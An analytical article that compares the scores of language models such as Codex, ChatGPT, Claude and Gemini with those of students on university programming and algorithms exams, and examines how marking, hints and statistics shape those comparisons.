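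The working group's look at the questions makes this conclusion doubtful. Its members obtained the CS2 questions, and two experienced instructors sorted them by the kind of course they would suit:

| Kind of question | Share of the CS2 questions |
|---|---|
| Introductory: built-in types such as strings, no complex algorithm | 83.3% |
| Object-oriented: classes or methods | 9.3% |
| Data structures: trees, queues, graphs or a complex algorithm | 7.4% |

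In programming, a class is a template that bundles data with the functions that work on it. A bank account class might hold a balance and have functions for paying in and withdrawing. The percentages would fit a set of 54 questions, with 45 introductory, five on classes and four on data structures.

The instructors agreed almost perfectly. The working group measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

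kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters here because most of the questions had the same label. Two people who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree on about 71% of them. The instructors' kappa of 0.94 means they agreed on about 98% of the questions. In a set of 54, that would be one disagreement, so the high share of introductory material hardly depended on which instructor assigned the labels.

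If every question had carried the same marks, Codex could have failed all the object-oriented and data-structures questions and still scored up to 83%, more than the 78% it earned on the CS1 tests. The harder questions may have carried more marks, and Codex may well have solved some of them. The working group reports how many questions were of each kind but not how Codex did on each, so a place in the top quarter is weak evidence that Codex could handle data structures.

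It is better evidence about introductory questions. Students in a second course have usually passed the first, so on average they are probably stronger than the 71 students in the earlier comparison. To reach the top quarter of the second-course group, Codex had to outscore many students who already knew basics such as loops. Introductory questions can also be difficult, since a short function that handles strings can have awkward special cases.

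Still, the content was not much harder than before. The instructors found that almost all the CS2 questions were small exercises, and few needed more than one function. Using the same method, one of them judged 98.8% of the problems in HumanEval, the benchmark released with Codex, to be introductory. The CS2 questions were more varied than HumanEval's, but they were still close to the short, self-contained tasks for which Codex first became known.

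Even GPT-4 did much worse on harder problems. On APPS, its code passed every test on 62.9% of the introductory problems, 35.8% of the job-interview problems and 10.8% of the competition problems. The competition problems go beyond what most courses ask, and an instructor who reviewed a sample of the collection would not use many of its problems in any course. Still, if difficulty affected a much stronger model than Codex this much, Codex's success on mostly introductory questions is a poor guide to how it would have done on an exam on trees, queues and graphs. Algorithms exams, which people often mark by hand, come closer to testing that.

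## ChatGPT in exams marked by people: algorithms and OCaml

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, report that ChatGPT passed a second-year exam in algorithms and data structures at the University of Tübingen by half a mark. Two researchers copied out its answers by hand, and teaching assistants marked them along with the scripts of about 200 students, who sat the exam on 16 February 2023. The exam covered trees, graphs and the complexity of algorithms, and asked for drawings and proofs as well as programs, whereas the CS2 questions that Codex answered were mostly introductory.

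### An extra script in the pile

The exam was a single file in LaTeX, a text-based typesetting format, and even its figures were written as code, so the researchers could paste every question into ChatGPT. In *Performance of Large Language Models in a Computer Science Degree Program*, Krüger and Gref (2023) scored GPT-3.5 at 79.9% over ten modules of another German degree, but they had to leave out some picture tasks and had no student scores for comparison.

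Bordt and von Luxburg told ChatGPT to give short, precise answers and did not try to steer it towards better ones. When it replied with LaTeX code for a formula or a graph, they drew the result on the exam sheet. For one question it produced a jumble of characters instead of a graph. They copied this onto the sheet as well, and the marker gave it no points.

Ten teaching assistants marked all the scripts in one room on one day, each taking a single question. Dividing the work by question made the comparison fairer, because a strict marker was equally strict with ChatGPT and the students. The assistants did not know about the experiment, and a researcher who sat with them saw no sign that anyone had noticed it.

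Each of the ten questions was worth 4 marks, for a total of 40, and 20 marks were enough to pass. But only a candidate's best nine questions counted, so nobody could actually score more than 36. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got 20.5. A few weeks later the researchers gave the exam to GPT-4, which got 24 under the same marking scheme, although this time the marking was not blind. Bordt and von Luxburg also give the students' average for each question:

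| Question (4 marks each) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Student mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Growth of functions | 2 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 2. Multiple choice | 3 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 3. Data structures | 3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 4. Hashing and spanning trees | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 5. Depth-first search | 2.5 | 3 | 2.9 |
| 6. Connected components | 1 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 7. Shortest paths | 1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 8. Analysing algorithms | 3 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
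| 9. Cheapest path across a grid | 4 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 10. Prove or disprove | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Total, best nine | 20.5 | 24 | 23.9 |

The student column adds up to 24.6 rather than 23.9, presumably because the total leaves out the 0.7 marks the average student scored on the question that didn't count. Both models scored zero on their uncounted question, so their totals didn't change.

GPT-3.5 lost 13 marks on questions 4, 6, 7 and 10. The first part of question 4, for example, involved placing five values in a hash table, and neither model earned a mark for it. A hash table stores each value in a slot chosen by a formula, here h(x) = (7x + 2) mod 11, where "mod 11" means the remainder after division by 11. For the value 2, the formula gives 16 mod 11 = 5, so 2 goes into slot 5. The other values, 3, 7, 15 and 1, go into slots 1, 7, 8 and 9. No two values share a slot, so a student only has to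 do the arithmetic five times.

ChatGPT lost several other marks on similar work, such as listing the order in which a standard algorithm visits the points of a graph. Bordt and von Luxburg count these among the easiest exercises for the students, who do them on paper, one step at a time. ChatGPT had instructions to be brief, and the researchers deliberately did not ask it to reason step by step, since similar advice might have helped the students too. That rule is fair, but it probably hurt ChatGPT most on these questions.

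Question 9 went the other way. It showed a board with a cost on every square and asked for the cheapest route from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only down or right. The standard solution starts in the top left corner and works out the cheapest total for reaching each square from the totals already found:

total for a square = its own cost + the smaller of the totals for the square above and the square to the left

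GPT-3.5 gave the formula and a program for it and got full marks, while the students averaged 1.7 out of 4. The formula is hard to find for someone who has seen few such problems, but it appears in a lot of teaching material. Bordt and von Luxburg think it is reasonable to assume that ChatGPT had seen many similar exercises with solutions.

ChatGPT's narrow pass is sensitive to small marking errors. The marker of question 3 overlooked a partial mistake, and ChatGPT would have scored exactly 20 had they caught it. GPT-4's 24 comes from a single sitting, marked once and not blind, so its 0.1 lead over the student mean is effectively a tie. Neither score can be converted into a rank without the individual student totals.

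### A term of OCaml at McGill

A larger comparison, covering a whole term, does give a rank. *Can ChatGPT Pass An Introductory Level Functional Language Programming Course?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) entered ChatGPT as a student in a second-year course at McGill University. The course uses the language OCaml to teach functional programming, a style in which programs consist mainly of functions that compute results from their inputs. Every expression in OCaml has a type, such as a whole number or a list of strings, and the compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, rejects code whose types don't fit together.

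Geng and colleagues used the homework and exams from autumn 2022, after ChatGPT's training data ends. An autograder marked five ChatGPT answers to each of the 31 homework questions, and the researchers averaged the marks. Teaching assistants marked the midterm and final exam with the rubric used for students. The researchers do not mention whether the assistants knew which answers were ChatGPT's.

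On the homework, ChatGPT got full marks for 16 questions and nothing for nine. Eight of those nine programs did not compile, so the autograder could not run them and gave them no marks, whether or not the idea was sound. On the final exam, ChatGPT earned about 63 of the 75 marks for writing code and 15 of the 20 for a proof, but only 15.5 of the 45 for conceptual questions, such as working out the type of a given expression. As in Tübingen, it was better at writing programs than at working out what a given program does without running it.

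The researchers then tried again with help on the questions where ChatGPT had lost marks:

| | Weight | Score alone | Rank alone | Score with help | Rank with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 30% | 64% | 271 | 78% | 233 |
| Midterm | 20% | 74.5% | 225 | 79.5% | 155 |
| Final exam | 50% | 64.4% | 170 | 81.0% | 121 |
| Whole course | 100% | 66% | 220 | 80% | 155 |

The ranks are out of 314. The homework and course scores are calculated from the published marks and weights. They may be off by a couple of points because the published tables give different subtotals for some exams.

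Geng and colleagues summarise the result as a grade of 67%, or B−, and 155th place, but these two figures seem to come from different conditions. Working alone, ChatGPT scored very close to 67% and ranked 220th, at about the 30th percentile. It reached 155th place, in the middle of the class, only with help, when it scored about 80%.

### Whether hints keep the comparison equal

The researchers describe the help as similar to what a student might get from teaching staff in office hours. It took four forms: rewording the question, giving a hint, showing a worked example and supplying test cases.

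One homework question was about Church numerals, which represent a number n as a function that applies another function n times. The course had swapped the usual order of the two inputs, but ChatGPT kept using the usual order. When the researchers renamed the numerals "Charles numerals", ChatGPT followed the definition in the question. Finding this fix takes a person who understands both the question and the mistake.

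The researchers gave ChatGPT more help on the exams, which the students taking them did not get. On a multiple-choice question with five serious options, they told ChatGPT that its first choice was wrong, which left four options, and gave it a hint about how OCaml numbers the items in a list. For a proof on the final exam, they told ChatGPT that its answer was wrong and showed it a complete solution to a similar problem, which raised its mark from 15 to 20 out of 20.

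The researchers gave hints only where the first answer had lost marks, so a hint could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Students would also score higher if somebody pointed out their wrong answers and let them revise only those.

For homework, the comparison with help is easier to defend. Students could go to office hours, and they could compile, test and debug their code on the course's online platform before they handed it in. The first round was arguably too harsh on ChatGPT, which had to get each program right without running it. A reasonable compromise is to count the homework with help and the exams without:

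0.3 × 78.3 + 0.2 × 74.5 + 0.5 × 64.4 ≈ 71%

That is about 4 points more than ChatGPT earned with no help. The other 9 points of the gain came from hints during exams, which the students did not get, so the 155th place mostly reflects that advantage.

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by rewriting all the questions in advance. Yeadon, Testrow and Peach (2024), in *A comparison of Human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 Performance*, did this with Python assignments from a Durham University physics course, in which students had to produce plots. They cut irrelevant text, simplified definitions and added suggestions for a good plot. GPT-4's average rose from 71.9% to 81.1%, still below the students' 91.9%. Although they treated every task the same way, they warn that preparing the text for the model may turn a comparison of humans with AI into a comparison of humans with human-assisted AI. The unaided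 score is the better one to compare with the marks of students who sat an exam alone. A student who used ChatGPT sensibly for homework might get something closer to the aided score.

### Nine newer models on the same homework

Three of the four researchers behind the McGill study later gave the same ten homework assignments to nine newer models. In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026) marked the answers more thoroughly but did not rank the models among students. They gave each model one whole assignment at a time, and repeated each assignment five times. After the compiler and the autograder checked the code, two experienced teaching assistants judged it for correctness, algorithm design and readability.

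A solution reached the top level, Mastery, only if it passed every test and followed the instructions. For example, a program that returned the right results but used a function the assignment banned got a lower level. The next levels down were Proficient, Developing and Beginning, and code that did not compile was classed as non-gradable.

Zhang and colleagues then converted the levels to McGill's grades. Their worked example gives Mastery 8.45 points, Proficient 6.95 and Developing 5.45. Beginning is worth 4.95 and non-gradable code nothing. The average in this table is calculated from those values, and the letter is the published one:

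| Model | Mastery | Non-gradable | Average | Published grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 73.6% | 8.7% | 7.18 | B+ |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3% | 12.1% | 6.95 | B |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 11.7% | 6.89 | B |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.9% | 27.9% | 5.67 | C+ |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.5% | 30.9% | 5.75 | C+ |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 40.8% | 42.6% | 4.30 | D |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.4% | 28.3% | 5.00 | D |
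| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.9% | 50.9% | 3.24 | F |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.8% | 67.9% | 2.16 | F |

Some of the letter grades are a little higher than the scores justify. The score for o3-mini is just below the 7.2 needed for its B+, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is just below the 5.7 needed for its C+. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B scored 4.30, well below the 4.7 needed for a D.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows what the averaging hides. Its solutions were 71.3% Mastery, 3.8% Proficient, 4.5% Developing and 8.3% Beginning, and the remaining 12.1% did not compile:

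0.713 × 8.45 + 0.038 × 6.95 + 0.045 × 5.45 + 0.083 × 4.95 + 0.121 × 0 ≈ 6.95

A hypothetical model whose every solution was Proficient, meaning nearly right, would also average 6.95 and get a B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions were usually flawless, but about one in eight didn't compile, and hardly any were Proficient. A student relying on Claude would need to recognise the failures, while one relying on the hypothetical model would need to be good at making small repairs.

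The conversion also gives a lot of weight to compiling. A program that compiles but passes almost none of its tests still gets 4.95 points, nearly 60% of what a perfect program gets. That explains why GPT-4o mini averages 0.7 points more than Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, although the two reached Mastery about equally often.

In 2023, ChatGPT got full marks for about half of the homework questions. The best of the newer models reached Mastery on 70% to 74% of theirs, although the marking was stricter and they had to handle whole assignments. The results suggest progress, but the two studies divided up the homework differently, and the assignments from 2022 may have been in the training data by 2025. The most theoretical assignments, in which students build parts of a small programming language, remained the hardest.

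*Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison over time because it tests three generations of GPT on the same 721 problems from a programming website. On the first try in OCaml, GPT-3.5 passed all the tests on 9% of the problems, GPT-4o on 36%, and GPT-5, with its reasoning mode switched off, on 52%. But among the OCaml programs that passed, the share with no warnings from tools that check style and maintainability fell from 61% for GPT-4o to 44% for GPT-5.

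Multiplying the two rates gives the share of problems solved both correctly and cleanly, which barely improved, from about 22% for GPT-4o to 23% for GPT-5. Most of the OCaml warnings were about readability, such as redundant parentheses, and GPT-5 may have had more of them partly because it solved harder problems that needed longer programs. A person marking for style might deduct marks for these issues, which an autograder that only runs tests would not detect.

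### What human markers reward and what they miss

A human marker can also give credit that an automated test would not. In question 6 of the Tübingen exam, ChatGPT had to draw a simplified version of a graph and then identify its sources (points with no arrows coming in) and sinks (points with no arrows going out). Its drawing was wrong, but the marker wrote "Folgefehler" (a consequential error) beside the later part and gave half a mark for it, apparently because the answer followed from the wrong drawing. Software that compared the answer with the correct one would have given nothing. Students benefit from the same leniency, so it doesn't distort the comparison, and the mark better reflects what the candidate could do.

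Markers who look for something of value in an answer can also reward a fluent wrong one. Question 10 asked whether a statement about minimum spanning trees was true. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. The statement was that if a network has only one such tree, then however its points are split into two groups, exactly one link between the groups has the lowest weight. This is false. A network could have three points in a row, A, B and C, with a link of weight 1 from A to B and another of weight 1 from B to C. Both links are needed to connect the points, so there is only one tree. But if B is in one group and A and C are in the other, both links run between the groups and have the same weight.

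ChatGPT said the false statement was true and wrote a proof that ran onto an extra page and ended with "as required". The marker gave it 1 mark out of 4, perhaps for a sensible step somewhere in the argument. The students averaged about the same, so many of them must have gone wrong too. Without that 1 mark, ChatGPT would have scored 19.5 and failed the exam.

Markers also disagree with one another. Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, had 28 people grade Java assignments from a first programming course, with four people grading each assignment. On a measure that corrects for chance, their agreement averaged 0.2 for correctness and less than 0.1 for readability. The researchers also included one assignment twice, and of the 22 graders who didn't notice, only one gave it the same grades both times. Most of the graders had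 never graded before, and the assignments were open-ended projects, which are harder to mark consistently than an exam question with a few marks for each part. Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul (2025), in *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education*, found that graders of computer science exams were more consistent with themselves but still disagreed notably with one another.

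This problem could affect the McGill ranks more than the Tübingen comparison. In Tübingen, the same person marked a given question for everybody on the same day. At McGill, the assistants marked ChatGPT's exams separately from the students', so they may have been stricter or more lenient than the colleagues who marked the students' exams. ChatGPT's better McGill result was about 13 or 14 points and 65 places above its other one, or roughly five places per point. If the assistants had marked its final exam 4 points too strictly, its course score would have fallen by 2 points and its rank by about ten places.

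Blind marking protects against a marker's opinion of AI only if the marker can't tell who wrote the answer. Yeadon and colleagues asked the three people who marked the Durham plots to guess who wrote them, and they were right about 85% of the time. Copying the answers out by hand, as the Tübingen researchers did, removes some of the clues. ChatGPT's answers were also harder to identify because some students' answers, as Bordt and von Luxburg note, were not much more meaningful than ChatGPT's strangest ones.

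## Five chatbots in a Java course at the University of Tartu

The McGill homework study gave the newer models letter grades but did not rank them against students. Two studies of a Java course at the University of Tartu in Estonia are more useful for comparing chatbots with students. *How Proficient Is Generative AI in an Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Course?* (Lepp and Kaimre, 2025) gave the course's tests and exam questions to ChatGPT-3.5 and Microsoft Copilot. *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (Lepp and Kaimre, 2026) gave the same tasks to five newer chatbots and compared them with the same students. Between the two studies, ChatGPT's exam result rose from roughly the 20th percentile to roughly the 87th.

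### Two tests and an exam

The course teaches object-oriented programming, in which a program consists mainly of classes. Java programmers call the functions in a class its methods. Students have taken a Python course, but most have never written Java.

In weeks 7 and 13, students take a programming test worth 16 marks. They have 105 minutes to write a whole program from a detailed outline, such as one that manages the rental of laptops and tablets. An automatic check shows only whether the required classes and methods exist, so students have to run and debug the program themselves. A program that does not compile scores zero.

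The final exam lasts an hour and is worth 33 marks: 1 for an integrity statement, 2 for each of 13 short questions, and 6 for a longer question that asks for explanations. Students may read documentation and search Google but may not compile or run code.

Lepp and Kaimre gave each chatbot three versions of each test. For the exam, they took ten questions from the pool for each topic and averaged the chatbot's marks on them. They pasted in the original Estonian text without further instructions. The course instructor graded the first answer using the students' marking scheme, whereas Codex had up to ten attempts per question in Auckland.

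The five chatbots tested in 2026 were M365 Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which students on the course most often reported using. All were free versions except Copilot, whose paid version Tartu students get through the university. Stronger models were available for a fee, and developers have released others since.

### Marks on the programming tests

| | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Gemini | Copilot | Claude | Student mean | Student median |
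|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1, version 1 | 15.75 | 15.75 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 13.76 | 15.75 |
| Test 1, version 2 | 15.75 | 15.75 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 14.55 | 15.6 |
| Test 1, version 3 | 15.75 | 15.75 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 14.95 | 15.7 |
| **Test 1 average** | 15.75 | 15.75 | 16 | 10.67 | 16 | 14.61 | 15.7 |
| Test 2, version 1 | 15 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 13.1 | 14.8 |
| Test 2, version 2 | 15 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 13.93 | 14.9 |
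| Test 2, version 3 | 15 | 15 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 13.51 | 14.5 |
| **Test 2 average** | 15 | 15.67 | 16 | 16 | 10.67 | 13.39 | 14.75 |

Only Gemini got full marks on all six programs. On each test, ChatGPT repeated the same small mistake in every version. On Test 1 it never specified the encoding of the input file, which determines how Java turns the stored bytes into text. On Test 2 it made methods public, so that any other class could call them, although the outline implied they should be private.

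ChatGPT-3.5 had made both mistakes in all three versions in 2025. Lepp and Kaimre suspected then that the Estonian wording of the requirement about private methods had confused it. They may be right, but they did not test this by giving the chatbots an English version.

### Zero for code that does not compile

Copilot's zero on Test 1 came from a quotation mark. Java puts text between double quotes and a single character between single quotes, so the character ' needs special treatment. Copilot wrote three single quotes in a row, as in the first of these lines, where the names are simplified:

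```
"number='" + getNumber() + '''     does not compile
"number='" + getNumber() + "'"     compiles
```

With that error corrected, the program would have earned 15 marks, short of full marks because of a mistake in another method. Copilot scored 16 on each of the other two tests, so its average would have been 15.67 instead of 10.67. Claude scored zero on Test 2 because its program lacked an import statement, a line that tells Java where to find a class the program uses. With that line added, the program would have earned full marks, and Claude's average would have been 16 instead of 10.67.

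Copilot would have passed two of the three versions of Test 1 with full marks and failed the third with zero. It averaged 10.67, below the 12 marks a student needs to pass, but the average is misleading because each student sits only one version.

The five chatbots wrote 30 programs worth a total of 480 marks and lost 37.5 marks. The quotation mark and the missing import that caused the two zeros account for 31 of the lost marks. Every program that compiled scored at least 15 out of 16.

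Two failures in 30 programs are too few to show that Copilot and Claude write less reliable Java than the other three. If every chatbot failed at that same rate of one in 15, each would have about a 34% chance of at least one failure in six programs. One or two of the five would therefore usually have a zero, as two do in the table.

The same rule applied to students, but they could compile their programs during the test, see an error message that pointed to the faulty line, and fix it. A student who still handed in code that did not compile had probably run out of time or failed to understand the error. Copilot was not given the error message. Lepp and Kaimre marked only first answers because people often rely on them at first. That is reasonable, but a student who pasted Copilot's program into a Java editor would have found the problem almost at once.

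### Why beating the student mean can say little

On Test 1, ChatGPT averaged 15.75 marks and the students 14.61. The students' median was 15.7, so ChatGPT was only 0.05 marks ahead of the middle student. On the first version of the test, ChatGPT scored two marks above the students' mean but exactly matched their median, so at least half of the students did as well or better.

Zeros pull the mean far below the median. Suppose that 11 of the 285 students who took Test 1 handed in code that did not compile, and that the other 274 averaged 15.2. The mean for the whole class would be

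(274 × 15.2 + 11 × 0) / 285 ≈ 14.61

which matches the published figure. If the scores of those 274 students had a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the mean) of about 1, the standard deviation for the whole class would be about 3.1, also as published. The real number of zeros is not public, and some students must have scored badly in the ordinary way, but a few zeros are enough to produce a gap of this size.

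In the 2025 results, ChatGPT-3.5 scored 15.25 on the third version of Test 1, above the student mean of 14.95. According to Lepp and Kaimre, that score was still below the lower quartile, which means about three quarters of the students scored higher.

The median is a weak benchmark on Test 1 because it was only a quarter of a mark below the maximum of 16. The same ceiling effect made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 hard to tell apart on the Auckland tests. ChatGPT would have scored full marks on Test 1 if it had specified the file encoding. Test 2 leaves a little more room above the median. ChatGPT's 15 on that test was only a quarter of a mark above the median, while its 12.13 in 2025 was well below it.

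### ChatGPT's rise on the exam

The exam separates the students better, with a mean of 26.9 out of 33, a median of 27.33 and a standard deviation of 3.62. If the scores followed a bell curve, a chatbot's percentile would depend only on how many standard deviations its score was from the mean:

z = (score − 26.9) / 3.62

For ChatGPT, z was −0.85 in 2025 and 1.14 in 2026. The percentiles in this table are estimates made in this way:

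| | Exam score | Estimated percentile | Published placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 (2025) | 23.82 | 20th | below the lower quartile |
| Copilot (2025) | 27.13 | 53rd | below the median |
| Copilot (2026) | 29.49 | 76th | within the upper quartile |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.5 | 76th | within the upper quartile |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.73 | 85th | above the upper quartile, below the top tenth |
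| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.95 | 87th | above the upper quartile, below the top tenth |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 31.01 | 87th | above the upper quartile, below the top tenth |

The estimates mostly agree with the published placements. On a bell curve, the top quarter would begin at about 29.3 marks and the top tenth at about 31.5. In 2026, Copilot and DeepSeek were so close to the top-quarter boundary that it is hard to be sure which side they were on. The estimate for Copilot in 2025 is wrong, because its score was below the median and its percentile must have been under 50. The students' scores have a longer tail at the low end than a bell curve does. Centring the curve on the median instead of the mean corrects the Copilot error and moves ChatGPT to about the 17th percentile in 2025 and the 85th in 2026, so the estimates are probably accurate to within a few percentile points.

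Lepp and Kaimre evidently gave the chatbots the mark for the integrity statement, although a chatbot can hardly declare that it worked without forbidden help. ChatGPT's topic averages in 2026 add up to 30.00, but its published total is 31.01. The other chatbots' totals show the same gap of one mark, as do both totals from 2025. Giving them the mark is fair if nearly all the students got it too. Without it, ChatGPT would have scored 30.01 in 2026 and dropped to about the 80th percentile.

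The published averages for each topic show where ChatGPT gained its seven marks:

| Topic | Marks | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and classes | 2 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Strings, files and lists | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Interfaces | 4 | 2.96 | 3.50 |
| Class hierarchy | 4 | 3.37 | 4.00 |
| Abstract classes | 4 | 3.18 | 3.63 |
| Graphics (with pictures) | 2 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Events | 2 | 1.45 | 1.95 |
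| Data streams | 2 | 1.80 | 1.91 |
| Exception handling | 2 | 1.86 | 1.91 |
| Data structures | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Long question | 6 | 4.30 | 5.70 |
| Integrity statement | 1 | 1 | 1 |

ChatGPT-3.5 scored zero on the graphics question because the researchers could not give it the pictures, so 1.4 marks of the rise came from ChatGPT becoming able to attempt that question. Without the graphics question and the integrity statement, its score rose from 76% to 95% of the remaining 30 marks. That gain is still large, but it took longer than the dates of the two studies suggest. GPT-3.5 already powered ChatGPT when it took the Tübingen exam in early 2023, and the researchers tested GPT-3.5 later only because it was free.

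### Pictures

The graphics questions used JavaFX, a Java toolkit for drawing windows and shapes. In some, the chatbot had to choose the code that produced a given picture, and in others it had to choose the picture that a piece of code would produce. One chatbot described a black square at the bottom and a red circle at the top when they were the other way round. Others described the expected output correctly and then chose the wrong picture.

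ChatGPT's average of 1.4 and the published spread of its marks fit seven right answers and three wrong ones, with no partial credit. By the same reasoning, Claude got six right, Copilot five and Gemini four. A real exam has one such question, so ChatGPT's result would depend heavily on whether it read the picture correctly. Its expected total would be about 31.6 if it did, just inside the estimated top tenth, and about 29.6 if it did not, which is the 77th percentile.

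### Rules about interfaces and abstract classes

In Java, an interface is mainly a list of methods that a class promises to provide. An abstract class is an incomplete class that other classes build on. This short program uses both:

```
interface Priced {
    int TAX = 24;
    double price();
}

abstract class Product implements Priced {
}

class Book extends Product {
    public double price() { return 20.0; }
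}
```

`Product` leaves the `price` method for `Book` to implement, which Java allows because `Product` is abstract. On some questions, DeepSeek, Copilot and Claude wrongly stated that an abstract class must implement all the methods itself. All five chatbots wrongly stated that an interface cannot contain a constant such as `TAX`. All except ChatGPT also wrongly claimed that a class must implement an interface if it has a method with the same name as one in the interface. For example, a class `Ticket` can have its own `price` method without implementing `Priced`.

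The chatbots lost few marks for these mistakes. Interfaces and abstract classes were worth 8 marks in total, of which ChatGPT averaged 7.1, Claude 7.3, Copilot 6.6 and Gemini 7.8. Lepp and Kaimre call the topics challenging for the chatbots, which is true compared with their nearly perfect answers about class hierarchy. But Lepp and Kaimre did not publish the students' marks for each topic, so the chatbots may have been better than most students on interfaces as well. Test 1 also required an abstract class that implements an interface, and every chatbot could write one. Their mistakes were in exam questions about unusual cases that rarely come up when writing a program.

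Another shared mistake concerned files of raw data. `writeUTF` stores a text and `readInt` reads a whole number, and all five chatbots assumed that `readInt` could not read what `writeUTF` had written. In fact it just takes the next four bytes and treats them as a number. For the text "ab", `writeUTF` stores the bytes 0, 2, 97 and 98: two for the length and one for each letter. `readInt` then returns

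2 × 65,536 + 97 × 256 + 98 = 156,002

The number is meaningless, but the program runs. Programmers have no good reason to do this on purpose, so the chatbots had probably seen few examples of it.

The long question asked for every valid answer, and the chatbots often gave only one. In one version, students list and explain every way to fill the gaps in a program, either with a single word or by leaving them blank. If a method works whether it is marked `public` or left unmarked, both answers count, but a chatbot would typically write only `public`. This looks like a habit from ordinary programming, where one working version is enough. The mistake was also common in 2025, but the chatbots lost fewer marks for it in 2026, when the five averaged between 5.05 and 5.73 out of 6, compared with 4.3 and 4.65 for the two earlier ones. When an answer was right, the explanation was usually good too.

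A small study at the University of Illinois found a similar difference between writing code and answering conceptual questions. Chen, Eggl and colleagues (2026), in *WIP*, gave 24 engineering assignments to six models, including GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All six got full marks on the four introductory programming tasks. On 12 short conceptual questions about numerical methods, their averages ranged from 87% to 97%. A teaching assistant marked these answers without knowing who had written them. The study gives no student scores, so the models can't be ranked against students.

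### Models from the second half of 2026

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have compared the models released in the second half of the year with students on an exam. *ChatGPT Solves All Tested Qiskit Homework Assignments* (2026) is about homework in quantum programming. The newer models would probably do better than the Tartu chatbots, at least on the exam, where there was still room to improve. *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of 85 engineering tasks, gives an idea of how fast models are improving. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is newer than the Gemini model in Tartu, scored about 14% at best, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 43% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 51%.

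Repeating the Tartu exam with these models would take little work apart from the marking. If another model did the marking, it would have to mark the students' papers too, because models can be much harsher than human markers. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models marked student projects that teaching assistants had already marked out of 100. GPT-6 Sol's marks averaged 48 points below the assistants', and Claude Opus 5.5's averaged 41 points below, although Opus's ranking of the projects was the closest to theirs. The models worked from a slightly different rubric and without a report on how the code ran, which may explain part of the gap. But if Opus marked a chatbot's exam that harshly and the researchers compared the result with the students' original marks, even an excellent paper could rank at the bottom of the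 class.

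## Ten models and 120 students on one exam at Peking University

A total mark does not show whether a model loses marks on the same questions as the students. In Tübingen, ChatGPT often lost marks on different ones. It got nothing for a routine hashing exercise, and full marks for the grid problem on which the students averaged 1.7 out of 4. The rank correlation between ChatGPT's marks and the students' average marks on the ten questions, calculated from the published table, is only about 0.33. It would be 1 if the two orderings were identical, about 0 if they were unrelated and −1 if one were the reverse of the other.

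Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids*, found much closer agreement at Peking University, where ten language models and 120 students solved the same eight problems. The researchers studied this because several teachers there run parallel classes of one course and set their own final exams, which makes it hard to tell whether a class did badly because the exam was harder or because the students were weaker. If models and students do poorly on the same problems, a teacher could use models to check an exam's difficulty.

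The exam was the spring 2026 final for one class of Data Structures and Algorithms B, which is well beyond a first programming course. The problems ranged from array processing and sorting to graphs and dynamic programming, the technique used in the Tübingen grid problem. Models and students submitted code to the same online judge, an autograder that limits each program's running time and returns verdicts such as "Wrong Answer" or "Time Limit Exceeded".

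After a failed submission, the models could use the verdict to repair their code for a limited number of rounds. This was closer to the students' situation than the procedures in Auckland, where Codex just got the same prompt again, or in Tartu, where only the first answer counted.

The table numbers the problems from easiest to hardest for the students. Attempts and running time are averages over the models that solved each problem.

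| Problem | Teacher's intended level | Models that solved it | Students who solved it | Attempts | Share of time limit used | Difficulty index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | 100% | 95.8% | 1.00 | 2.0% | 0.044 |
| 2 | Basic | 100% | 88.3% | 1.00 | 26.5% | 0.093 |
| 3 | Medium | 100% | 83.3% | 1.00 | 8.3% | 0.057 |
| 4 | Medium | 100% | 79.2% | 1.00 | 2.3% | 0.045 |
| 5 | Harder | 100% | 25.0% | 1.20 | 36.0% | 0.120 |
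| 6 | Medium-hard | 90% | 5.0% | 1.89 | 20.2% | 0.176 |
| 7 | Hard | 90% | 1.7% | 1.00 | 86.3% | 0.273 |
| 8 | Extremely hard | 10% | 0.0% | 3.00 | 11.0% | 0.682 |

### How much the 0.866 depends on one model

The rank correlation between the models' pass rates and the students' was 0.866. Every model solved the first five problems, so those five are tied in the models' ranking but not in the students'. No pair of problems is in the opposite order in the two rankings, so 0.866 is the highest correlation possible with these ties.

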